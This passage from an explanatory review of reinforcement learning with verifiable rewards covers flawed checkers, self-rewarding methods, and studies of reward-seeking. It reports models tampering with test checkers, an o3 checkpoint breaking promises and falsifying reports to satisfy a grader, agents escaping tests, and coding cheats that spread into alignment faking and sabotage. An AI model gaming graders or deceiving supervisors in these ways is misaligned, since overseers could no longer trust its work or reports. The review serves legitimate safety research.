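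In Wu and Tang's experiments, models tried to tamper with the checker and failed, went back to ordinary solutions, and later tampered successfully. This happened most readily when honest solutions rarely earned a reward. Phi-4-mini ended up tampering in 99.9% of its responses and solving 1.2% of the problems. Training against a checker that the model can alter may therefore be riskiest on the hard problems that developers most want to train on.

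But models do not always learn to exploit flawed tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined the original tests for MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. Of the base model's programs that a fuller set of tests rejected, 15.3% passed the original tests, although only about half of these proved to be wrong on inspection. The loose tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, left accuracy on held-out tests almost unchanged, and did not increase false positives over 800 steps. The flaws were specific to individual tasks, so the model may have had no general trick to learn.

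### Remedies and what they cost

If researchers know how often a checker errs, they can correct for it by replacing each reward r with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a at 10% and b at 20%, a reward of 1 becomes about 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes about −0.14. Right answers then average 1 again and wrong ones 0. The correction adds random variation, which grows as 1 − a − b approaches zero. GRPO would undo the correction, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any such rescaling. *Noise-corrected GRPO* therefore also adjusts for the changed standard deviation, and reports gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

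Such corrections assume that error rates stay fixed, but with an exploit, the false-positive rate can climb towards 100% as the model learns what triggers the error. Nobody has tested these methods against exploitable errors. A related correction also failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, even when it was given the true error rates. Only checking the answers again worked there.

*Checking the Checkers* collects results for several other remedies:

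| Remedy | Tested against | Result | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model reviews answers that a rule rejects | Right answers in unusual forms | Accuracy up 2.6 to 2.8 points | 6% more time per step; false positives unreported |
| Retraining a judge on text that fooled it | Meaningless responses | No collapses, against eight before | New text still fooled it 9% to 31% of the time |
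| Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests | Wrong programs that pass | About half of false positives gone | An audit with 16 samples per task |
| Securing the grading environment | Exploits by models using tools | Exploits down from 6.5% to 0.8% | Separate work for each environment |
| Penalizing internal activity linked to tampering | Test tampering | Tampering down from 99.9% to 24.9% | Needs access to the model's internals |

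A more accurate checker may improve the trained model very little. One checker was far better than a standard rule-based program at classifying fixed answers, but it improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Resistance to exploitation deserves at least as much attention as accuracy. *From Accuracy to Robustness* recommends using rules wherever they reliably accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, and combining rules with a model elsewhere. It prefers a model that outputs only a verdict to one that writes out an assessment first. Simple patterns fooled models that write assessments up to 77.9% of the time, while verdict-only models resisted exploitation well, both on fixed text and in training.

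Developers can also test a checker before they train on it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this with *fuzzing*, feeding a program many odd inputs to see what breaks. It considers mundane bugs, such as a checker that takes the first number in a response as the answer, or one that treats printed text as evidence that a program works. Fuzzing takes little compute compared with a training run, but it can't rule out bugs triggered by inputs that only a trained model would produce.

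Egashira and colleagues tried using their perfect checker on some steps and the flawed one on the rest. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on half the steps, which would be expensive if the reliable checker were a human expert. In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to write it alongside correct reasoning. Once every response contains the trigger, the flawed checker gives them all the same reward, so only the perfect checker still affects training.

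The evidence for all these defences is thin. The review counts seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on a single task or a few models. It found no method shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

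## Training without an answer key

Even a flawed checker relies on something the model did not produce, such as an answer key or a set of tests. Some methods remove this and let the model supply the grades, the problems or both. If these methods kept working, models could keep improving at questions nobody can answer yet.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's most common answer to a question as the right one. Intuitor, from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), rewards a model for being confident. An older method, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), has the model judge its own responses. R-Zero and *Absolute Zero* (2025) also have models write the problems.

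| Method | What goes in | What earns a reward | What still comes from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | Questions without answers | Matching the most common answer | The questions |
| Intuitor | Questions without answers | Confidence in each token | The questions |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | Open-ended instructions | The model's own verdict on its responses | Starting examples written by people |
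| R-Zero | A base model | Matching the most common answer; writing problems that divide the solver | Nothing beyond the base model and the training rules |
| Absolute Zero | A base model | Answers that agree with the result of running code | A program that runs the code |

### Letting the majority decide

TTRL samples 64 responses to each question and takes the most common final answer as the label. Responses that match the label get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the responses.

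Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that the samples are independent. If each is right with probability p, the chance that the majority of an odd number N is right is the sum, over every k above N/2, of

C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N−k)

This is the standard formula, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for the case where p is above 0.5. It works the same way below that:

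| Votes | Correct label if the model is right 60% of the time | If it is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |
| 65 | 95% | 5% |

More votes help the first model and hurt the second. When the second model's vote picks a wrong answer in a typical group, GRPO gives the wrong answers an advantage of about +0.82 and the right ones −1.22. Training on that question alone would push the model's accuracy on it below 40%, making the next vote even more likely to be wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a reward of this kind drives a model towards the answer it already favours, right or wrong.

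Most mathematics questions have many possible answers, so the right answer can win with a fifth of the votes if the wrong ones vary enough. Individual rewards can also be correct when the vote is wrong. When Zuo and colleagues began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the vote picked the right answer to only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Most responses were wrong in different ways, so they correctly received 0 because they didn't match the wrong answer that won. The 92% is still less reassuring than it sounds, because when the vote picks a wrong answer, every response that earns a positive reward is wrong.

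The measured gains were nevertheless large. Zuo and colleagues trained separately on the questions from each test, without the answers, and then scored the model on the same questions:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
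| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

Again, training can't be credited with the whole result in the first row, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reach 69.0% on MATH-500 with no training and no template. Results for the 1.5-billion-parameter version suggest the same. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so many of the original ones probably ran on until they were cut off.

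A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 is a better test because it could already reason at length. TTRL raised its AIME score from 51.7% to 69.2%, although the score is an average over only four responses to each of 30 questions.

### Why wrong votes can do little harm

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how a model can improve despite many wrong labels. Each update combines many questions, which all change the same parameters. In the paper's measurements, a question's own responses accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore matters mainly if it pushes the model in the same direction as other wrong labels.

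Summed over B questions, a shared signal grows in proportion to B, while unrelated errors grow only in proportion to √B. Going from 16 questions to 256 makes the signal 16 times as large but the errors only 4 times as large.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues scored the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base in several ways and compared each resulting update with the one from an answer key. A cosine of 1 means that the two updates point the same way, and a negative one means that they point in broadly opposite directions. (The estimates correct for sampling noise, so they can come out slightly above 1.)

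| Source of the rewards | Wrong rewards | Cosine with the answer-key update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Answer key with random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Answer key with errors that favour short responses | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| The same, with more errors | 31.4% | −0.13 |

So the example with two answers understates how well training on a large and varied batch can work. Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes and tested it on 134 hard problems, almost none of which were among its training questions. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

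Training with the answer key still worked better than training with votes. On MATH-500, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with the key. In an earlier comparison, doubling the number of questions per step didn't close the gap. The researchers can't fully explain it, but they found that errors from successive updates accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

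### Rewarding confidence

Intuitor ignores the final answer and measures how concentrated the model's predictions are. The score, called *self-certainty*, is the average over all tokens of

KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) × Σ log(V × p_j)

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, p_j is the probability of token j, and U gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an even split scores 0, a 90–10 split about 0.51 and a 99–1 split about 1.61. GRPO compares these scores within a group just as it would compare rewards for correct answers. The method works only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right.

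Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems, using the model's own confidence as the reward. Its MATH-500 score rose from 54.4% to 61.2%. Rewards based on an answer key or a majority vote each raised it to 63.6%, so rewarding confidence produced about three-quarters of that gain.

When a frozen copy of the starting model measured the confidence, the model in training learned around step 100 to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its answers, and its accuracy collapsed. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by measuring confidence with the current model. According to *Checking the Checkers*, their run stayed stable for 150 steps, but self-certainty collapsed in longer runs by other researchers.

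### Models that judge and write problems

According to Zuo and colleagues, early work on self-rewarding models mostly concerned open-ended instructions. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested self-judging on Countdown, a number game where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that could already follow instructions improved from just over 60% to over 80%. The base version learned with only one of the two judging prompts tested. The judgements became less accurate around step 200, apparently because the model was exploiting them, and then recovered. These results are encouraging for tasks with easy checks, but they are little evidence about tasks where judging is as hard as solving.

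R-Zero uses one model to write problems and another to solve them. He et al. explain that the solver learns from majority votes, while the writer's reward is highest when the solver is about 50% confident. A penalty for repetition keeps the problems varied. The 50% target should produce problems of a useful difficulty, but it also steers the writer away from problems where the solver's votes are most reliable.

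*Absolute Zero* gets its answers by running code. Suppose the model writes a program that sorts a list and doubles each number, so the input [3, 1] returns [2, 6]. The model can then practise predicting the output, finding an input that gives a certain output, or reconstructing the program from examples. Before using a task, the system runs the program and rejects the task if the program fails, is unsafe or gives inconsistent results. The method needs no human question writers, but it still checks answers exactly by running code, so its success would not show that a model can grade itself.

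### Collapse in longer runs

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority votes on much larger sets of questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on three competitions outside the training data. Its accuracy roughly doubled at its peak, and for a while it kept pace with a model trained on the answer key. But on DAPO's 17,000 problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on the answer key kept improving.

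The training reward jumped as accuracy fell. By then the model was writing almost random text, followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. Majority voting gives this strategy the maximum reward, because if every sampled answer is 7, every answer matches the majority. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that reasoned correctly but then gave "0" as its final answer.

He and colleagues tested five rewards based on a model's votes or confidence, and tuned four training settings to try to prevent collapse. Nearly every run eventually got worse. Even the most stable combination for majority voting collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, and rewarding low entropy led to repetition. Runs that used majority voting or self-certainty declined more gradually.

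Over 600 steps, runs with 32 or 128 training problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. This helps explain why TTRL succeeded on the 30 AIME questions. With so few questions, the model soon gives the same answer to each one every time, so all the rewards in a group are equal and GRPO provides no further learning signal. With a steady supply of new questions, the model continues to be rewarded for a general habit of producing matching answers.

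He and colleagues also trained a model on 32 problems chosen because the model's majority answer to them was usually wrong. Almost none of the labels were right, but the model's scores on two competitions still rose. As with random rewards on Qwen models, most of the gain can't have come from rewarding correct answers.

Average scores can hide damage before a visible collapse. *Checking the Checkers* covers a study by Lin and colleagues that tracked, problem by problem, three models trained on majority votes. The models stopped solving 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve another 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed level or rose.

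### Attempts to prevent collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before collapse. Shafayat and colleagues could find a good stopping point with answers to 1% of the DAPO problems. Training on the easiest third of the problems also prevented collapse for three passes through the data. The researchers could select those problems without an answer key, by measuring how strongly the model's votes agreed.

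They also had the starting model vote once on every question and kept those labels throughout training. This was more stable and worked about as well as voting again during training. A frozen label is safer than Intuitor's frozen scorer because the model can't change the label by writing differently. But Wilson and colleagues found that frozen labels gave a much weaker update than fresh ones of similar accuracy, so the added stability may come with less effective training.

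Other methods use the majority vote more cautiously. *Co-rewarding* also asks each question in different words, so that the model's answers have to agree across versions. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases rewards on the whole distribution of answers, because keeping only the most common one discards useful information about the rest. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a vote from a limited number of samples is more reliable on some questions than on others, so some need more caution. None of these methods can correct an error that the model makes consistently.

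Even a small amount of outside information helps more. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check answers before the vote. *Checking the Checkers* reports that only 25% to 39% of the answers this check accepted were right, but giving the accepted answers extra weight still beat plain voting in all 15 comparisons. Discarding all other answers did harm. In another study, requiring a formal proof of the majority answer gave an average score of 35.40, compared with 35.56 with an answer key. In a third study, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

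### Writing, medicine and open research

Some problems can be checked automatically even without an answer key. Lean can check a proposed proof in seconds, even if nobody knew how to prove the theorem, as long as someone has stated the theorem correctly. Most open research has no equivalent check. An experiment can take months, and no program can determine whether a question was worth asking.

Some fields have reference answers but no program that can reliably check a model's answers against them. One solution is to base the reward on how likely the model is to give the reference answer after its own reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* reports that on general questions, one version of this reward ranked a right response above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker. This reward still gives too little credit to correct answers worded differently from the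 reference.

For writing or medical advice, developers often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a judge model marks one by one. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for plain language. A response that meets the first and last criteria would earn 7 out of 10. People or models can write the rubrics, and the quality of the rubrics affects the results. In work by Gunjal and colleagues, which the review covers, rubrics written without a reference answer led to a score of 32.0 on a medical test, compared with 35.9 for rubrics written with one.

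Judges make mistakes about individual criteria, and training can make these mistakes more common. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, among the criteria a weak judge marked as newly satisfied during a medical model's training, the share marked wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a stronger judge. But when other judges compared whole responses without the rubric, they still preferred the starting model's responses over the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts. The rubric had evidently left out things that made a response good, which more accurate marking could not fix.

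Creative writing is harder still, because the judge used for the final test may share the weaknesses of the one used in training. In one study, models trained against reasoning judges also fooled the stronger evaluation judge, winning 89.6% of its creative-writing comparisons. A high win rate from a model judge is therefore weak evidence of good writing. Rubrics can still be useful. Scores fell only gradually as rubrics became less complete, and training with a checklist judge produced better models than training with some reward models that were more accurate on a standard test.

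### Whether gains in mathematics carry over

Developers could avoid some of these problems if training on mathematics also improved other abilities. Zhao and colleagues tested their 3-billion-parameter model on several tasks after training it only on mathematics:

| Test | Before | Answer key | Majority vote | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| Predicting what a program returns | 23.6 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 41.6 |
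| Writing programs | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| Broad knowledge | 37.7 | 40.3 | 39.8 | 37.9 |
| Open-ended instructions | 3.7 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 7.1 |

Training with an answer key made the model better at predicting what programs return but not at writing them. Rewarding the model's confidence helped with both. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the confidence reward applies to the whole response instead of just the result.

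Better formatting may account for part of these gains. The 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 0.2% on grade-school mathematics because it answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense. After training on mathematics with an answer key, its score on writing programs also rose, from 0% to 5.6%. It had probably learned to give usable responses, which would help on almost any test.

Results from larger models provide little more evidence that gains from training carry over broadly to other tasks. R1-Zero got better at mathematics but worse at following instructions, which DeepSeek fixed in R1 with further training that included other tasks.

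## Learning the task or learning to please the grader

Two models can earn the same high reward for different reasons. In a well-known example, researchers trained an agent in a simple video game by rewarding it for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, and as long as the coin stayed at the end, it behaved just like an agent searching for the coin.

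*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026), studies a version of this problem in language models. A model might do what its users or developers want, or what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the output, such as a program that marks a safety test, the checker in RLVR, or a monitor that watches the model after release. The paper defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

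If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a model that pursues the task give the same answers and get the same advantages. Developers can expose the coin agent by moving the coin, because running right then no longer earns reward. No training problem can expose a reward-seeker that predicts the grader well, because pleasing the grader never gets a low score. Its behaviour may differ from that of a model that pursues the task only where the grader makes mistakes or nobody is grading. For example, a model that checks its code only because it predicts hidden tests may skip the check when it predicts none.

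Reward-seeking is not the same as reward hacking. Meinke (2026), one of the study's authors, separates them in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* with four cases:

| | Doesn't think about the reward | Thinks about what earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| Does the intended task | Solves a coding problem normally | Considers faking the tests, expects the grader to notice, and solves the problem |
| Exploits a flaw | A boat in a racing game spins in circles to collect points | Fakes the tests because it expects a higher reward |

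The top right case is the hardest to detect, because the model's behaviour is exactly what the developers wanted.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

In the 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", the researcher Alex Turner argued that training a model on reward doesn't by itself make reward the model's goal. GRPO, for example, uses the reward only to adjust the model's parameters. The reward doesn't have to appear in the model's input, and the model doesn't need any representation of it.

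Turner describes a robot with a simple internal rule to grab any trash that appears near the centre of its view, an example Betley (2026) repeats in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*. If the rule earns reward, training strengthens it, and nothing in the resulting robot needs to refer to reward. *Physics of RL* describes an extreme case, in which a model that has memorised a good action for every training situation could earn full reward forever without any concept of reward.

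This argument shows that reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but doesn't rule it out. A model can work out what the grader would reward, and training will strengthen this habit if it leads to higher scores. A language model is more likely to start doing this than a trash-collecting robot, because it was trained on text about graders, tests and reinforcement learning before its own training on rewards began. Højmark and colleagues argue that broad training should favour the habit. Working out what the grader rewards can raise scores on nearly every kind of problem, while a more specialised trick helps with only one.

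Models in training do sometimes reason this way. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The researchers picked this example for its clarity, but in their tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of responses. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that AI agents that had broken out of a test seemed mainly focused on how the test was scored.

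Reading a model's chain of thought is still a poor way to measure reward-seeking. A model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, and its written reasoning often doesn't match its actions. Telling the model in its prompt what the grader prefers doesn't work well either, because capable models recognise the test. One model chose what users wanted, reasoning that graders would reward that choice.

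### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore used *synthetic document finetuning* before testing the model. This method trains a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts that all treat some claim as true. The model comes to treat the claim as background knowledge, so nothing in the test prompt reveals the experiment.

The first experiments concerned harmless choices in Python code, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a one-line "comprehension". Suppose that, according to the documents, graders reward comprehensions, and the model starts writing more of them. It may be doing so to please the grader, or because it has inferred that users like comprehensions too. The second possibility caused trouble in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership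 must support the law, and wrote comprehensions.

To remove this ambiguity, the researchers set the grader against another authority. They trained two copies of the same model:

- One copy read that the grader prefers comprehensions and that users prefer loops.
- The other read that the grader prefers loops and that users prefer comprehensions.

The *grader gap* is the share of comprehensions in the first copy's code minus the share in the second's. If the copies follow the grader, the first writes comprehensions and the second writes loops, so the gap is near 100 percentage points. If they follow users, the first writes loops and the second writes comprehensions, so the gap is near −100. If the documents only made comprehensions more familiar, both copies would write more of them and the gap would stay near zero.

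The researchers repeated this with two other style choices, and with OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law in place of users. Each side of a conflict had about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens. The documents described only what each authority preferred and never showed an AI model following the preference, because the model trained on them might have copied that behavior.

They then checked the method on models whose aims they already knew. They trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy sided with the authority it had been trained to please. They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. The one based on gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with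 33 for the unmodified model. A second, based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, changed much less. According to the team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), this matched Redwood's view of how thoroughly each model had learned to reward-hack.

The unmodified model's gap of 33 points shows that a model can produce what the grader favors fairly often without being trained to cheat.

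### Breaking a promise

The main experiment used checkpoints from an o3 training run that aimed only at capability, with no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. When the documents contrasted two other authorities, such as users and the leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. So the model hadn't just become more responsive to authorities in general.

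Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with honesty. In a test called Broken Promises Coding, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, but it can't complete the task without that tool. One copy had read that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had read the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

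| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Percentage points can mislead when a rate is already near 0% or 100% and has little room to change, so the researchers also compared odds for coding style. The change of belief about doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

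The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion changed little, so nearly all of the gap between the two copies comes from the one that learned the opposite. That copy became honest even though its documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done no matter what. Its honesty might not last if it believed that the grader rewarded something else, or that nobody was grading.

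### How far the result goes

The checkpoints come from one training run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers limit their conclusions to the kinds of task tested, and the trend varied in strength even among the coding tasks. They also can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one authority.

The absolute rates are less trustworthy than the gaps between the two copies. At the early checkpoint, both copies broke their promises much less often than the model had before reading the documents. The researchers suspect that reading thousands of documents about honesty made both copies more honest, regardless of how the documents described the grader.

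A fixed bias in the documents couldn't easily explain why the gap grew during training, but a change in how the model used them might explain part of it. On some tasks, the models seldom recalled what the documents had taught them. If a later checkpoint recalled it more often, the grader gap would grow even if the model's preference for the grader had stayed the same. Gaps between other authorities could stay near zero, because a model with no preference between two authorities would show no gap however often it recalled the documents.

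*rl creates split personas* proposes another explanation for such checkpoints, in which training for capability gives a model a strong habit of completing tasks. When the habit leads to something an aligned assistant obviously shouldn't do, the model finds an interpretation in which the developers wanted it. This fits the late checkpoint's high rate of broken promises before it read any documents. It fits the drop to 9% less well, since a simple habit of completing tasks shouldn't weaken when the documents say that the leadership wants completion and only the grader wants honesty.

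The one reported attempt to repeat the study on another model family, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), found no effect. It applied the method to published checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR. vigji did the work as a project for a training course. Olmo's developers had trained it on preferences before RLVR, whereas the o3 run focused on capability alone. The result is evidence against the idea that RLVR always produces reward-seekers, but it doesn't refute the o3 finding.

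Yet RLVR did make Olmo mention more often that it might be in a test. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* reports that such remarks were rare in pretraining, at about 1%, rose with supervised training, fell sharply during preference training and rose again with RLVR. Their frequency roughly doubled between two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model that differed only by about three extra weeks of RLVR. A model may notice the grader and still ignore its preferences, and the two Olmo results together suggest that awareness can grow without reward-seeking.

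### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to ask when training would produce a reward-seeker. Let p be the share of rollouts in which the model reasons about the reward, R the average reward of those rollouts, and S the average reward of all the others. The average reward is then

pR + (1 − p)S

At first p is tiny. If R is larger than S, training favors rollouts that reason about the reward, and p rises. But the other rollouts also improve with practice, and they get most of the practice early on because they are far more common. If S catches up with R while p is still small, reasoning about the reward no longer has an advantage and stops spreading. Similarly, rare trigger phrases failed to spread in the experiments with flawed checkers because ordinary arithmetic improved too quickly.

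With only one kind of task, reward-seeking takes over if it starts with a large enough advantage and ordinary skill improves slowly. It can also take over without an initial advantage if the model gets better at reward-seeking much faster than at the task itself.

Adding more kinds of task changes the race. The push towards reward-seeking on one task is proportional to

p(1 − p)(R − S)

With p at 1%, R at 0.6 and S at 0.4, the push is about 0.002. Suppose there are 100 kinds of task, and half the push on each carries over to every other. The total push on each is then 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5 times as large, or about 0.1. If skill at one task doesn't carry over to the others, S improves no faster than before, so reward-seeking has a much better chance of becoming common before ordinary skill catches up.

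*Physics of RL* calls the smallest number of tasks at which reward-seeking wins the *critical diversity*. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start of training, the more tasks it needs to win, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. So making reward-seeking rare before training delays it, but may not prevent it if developers keep adding new kinds of task.

These conclusions assume that reward-seeking starts with an advantage. A commenter on *Physics of RL* objected that it might only accompany ordinary skill without adding to it. Knowing that the grader rewards right answers doesn't help a language model solve an equation. This objection is strongest for mathematics with a reliable answer key, where the grader rewards what the user wants. It is weaker for coding tasks with hidden or flawed tests, where guessing what the tests cover can raise the score. In this model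 of reward-seeking, fixing a checker also removes part of the advantage a language model gets from thinking about the checker.

Another commenter noted that arithmetic also transfers between tasks without being reward-seeking. So does the general reasoning that developers want, so varied training should favour that too. *Physics of RL* leaves this out because it treats everything except reward-seeking as a local skill. It also sorts every rollout into one of two types and assumes that improving at one type doesn't help the other.

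*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published in December 2026 by Apollo Research's Teun van der Weij and co-authors, addresses several of the same questions. Their framework for measuring training pressures, Trait Selection Decomposition, lets researchers test arguments that had mostly been verbal. They checked the framework against real training runs. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. If the prediction holds for frontier models, the variety that helps a model reason broadly may also help it learn about graders.

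### What the starting model contributes

When pursuing the task and pursuing the grader's approval earn exactly the same reward, the reward doesn't favor either, so the result depends on which was more common at the start. Geodesic shows this with three internal "cognitive patterns". One usually fails the task. The other two usually succeed during training, but only one of them would still do so outside training.

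In this toy model, the push on each pattern equals its current share multiplied by its advantage. If the failing pattern has 90% of the total, the aligned one 6% and the misaligned one 4%, and rewards are 0 for failure and 1 for success, the average reward is 0.1. The pushes on the two successful patterns are

0.06 × 0.9 = 0.054 and 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036

The aligned pattern gets the larger push only because it began with the larger share, and Geodesic proves that its lead keeps growing. If the two shares were swapped, the misaligned pattern's lead would grow instead. The reward curves would be identical in both runs, and the difference would appear only outside training.

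This amplification comes partly from how the toy model represents choices. In the earlier simplified procedure, which keeps correct rollouts and trains on them, two behaviours with equal success rates would stay in the same ratio. Geodesic lists other ways of representing choices as an open question. Its simulations show that chance in the first few batches can determine which pattern becomes dominant, particularly when batches are small.

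Good behaviour at the start of training offers less protection when misaligned behaviour earns more reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts solve 80% of tasks and a hack always works. A model that begins with few hacks learns the honest method first, but with enough further training it switches to the hack because it earns more reward. Developers who stopped training early would see only the honest phase.

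Evidence from real training runs supports the idea that both starting frequency and reward matter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared predictions with results across 318 runs. How common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning helped to predict how common it would be afterwards, but some behaviours changed dramatically. Predictions improved when the researchers also considered how well the behaviour scored. For each batch, they estimate a behaviour's gain as proportional to

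π × Ā

where π is the share of rollouts that show the behaviour and Ā is their average advantage. A behaviour in 10% of rollouts with an advantage of +0.5 would gain 0.05 units, while one in 1% of rollouts with an advantage of +2 would gain only 0.02.

*SimHack* (2026) uses similar arithmetic to predict, before training starts, when reward hacking will become noticeable. It simulates correct and hacking responses to each training prompt and estimates how strongly success on one prompt affects behaviour on others. Both approaches require someone to identify the behaviour in a set of rollouts. This is feasible for a hack, which leaves a trace in the code, but much harder for a motive that produces ordinary, correct answers.

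### When cheating spreads to other conduct

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat at coding could change a model's behaviour far beyond coding. They gave a pretrained model information about how to exploit tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own training. As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code, although it had not been rewarded for doing so. After ordinary safety training on chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

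In *inoculation prompting*, the training prompt tells the model that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this exercise. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. Preventing the cheating also worked, as did more varied safety training.

A plausible explanation is that cheating against the developers' wishes teaches a model to disregard those wishes, while permitted cheating teaches it only to follow unusual instructions. A successful hack earns the same reward in both cases, which is strong evidence that the reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns. However, Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial fix and cite later work in which it still led to unwanted behaviour elsewhere. The method also requires developers to know or suspect that a training task invites cheating.

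Good behaviour can also spread. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to reward beneficial traits. The model improved on dozens of tests of aligned and beneficial behaviour, including some outside the areas it was trained on, and the gains persisted when researchers pressed it to misbehave.

These results are encouraging, but a reward-seeker that recognised the tests would also score well on them. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier study in which alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Giving copies of the OpenAI model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards would test more directly whether its good behaviour depends on the grader.
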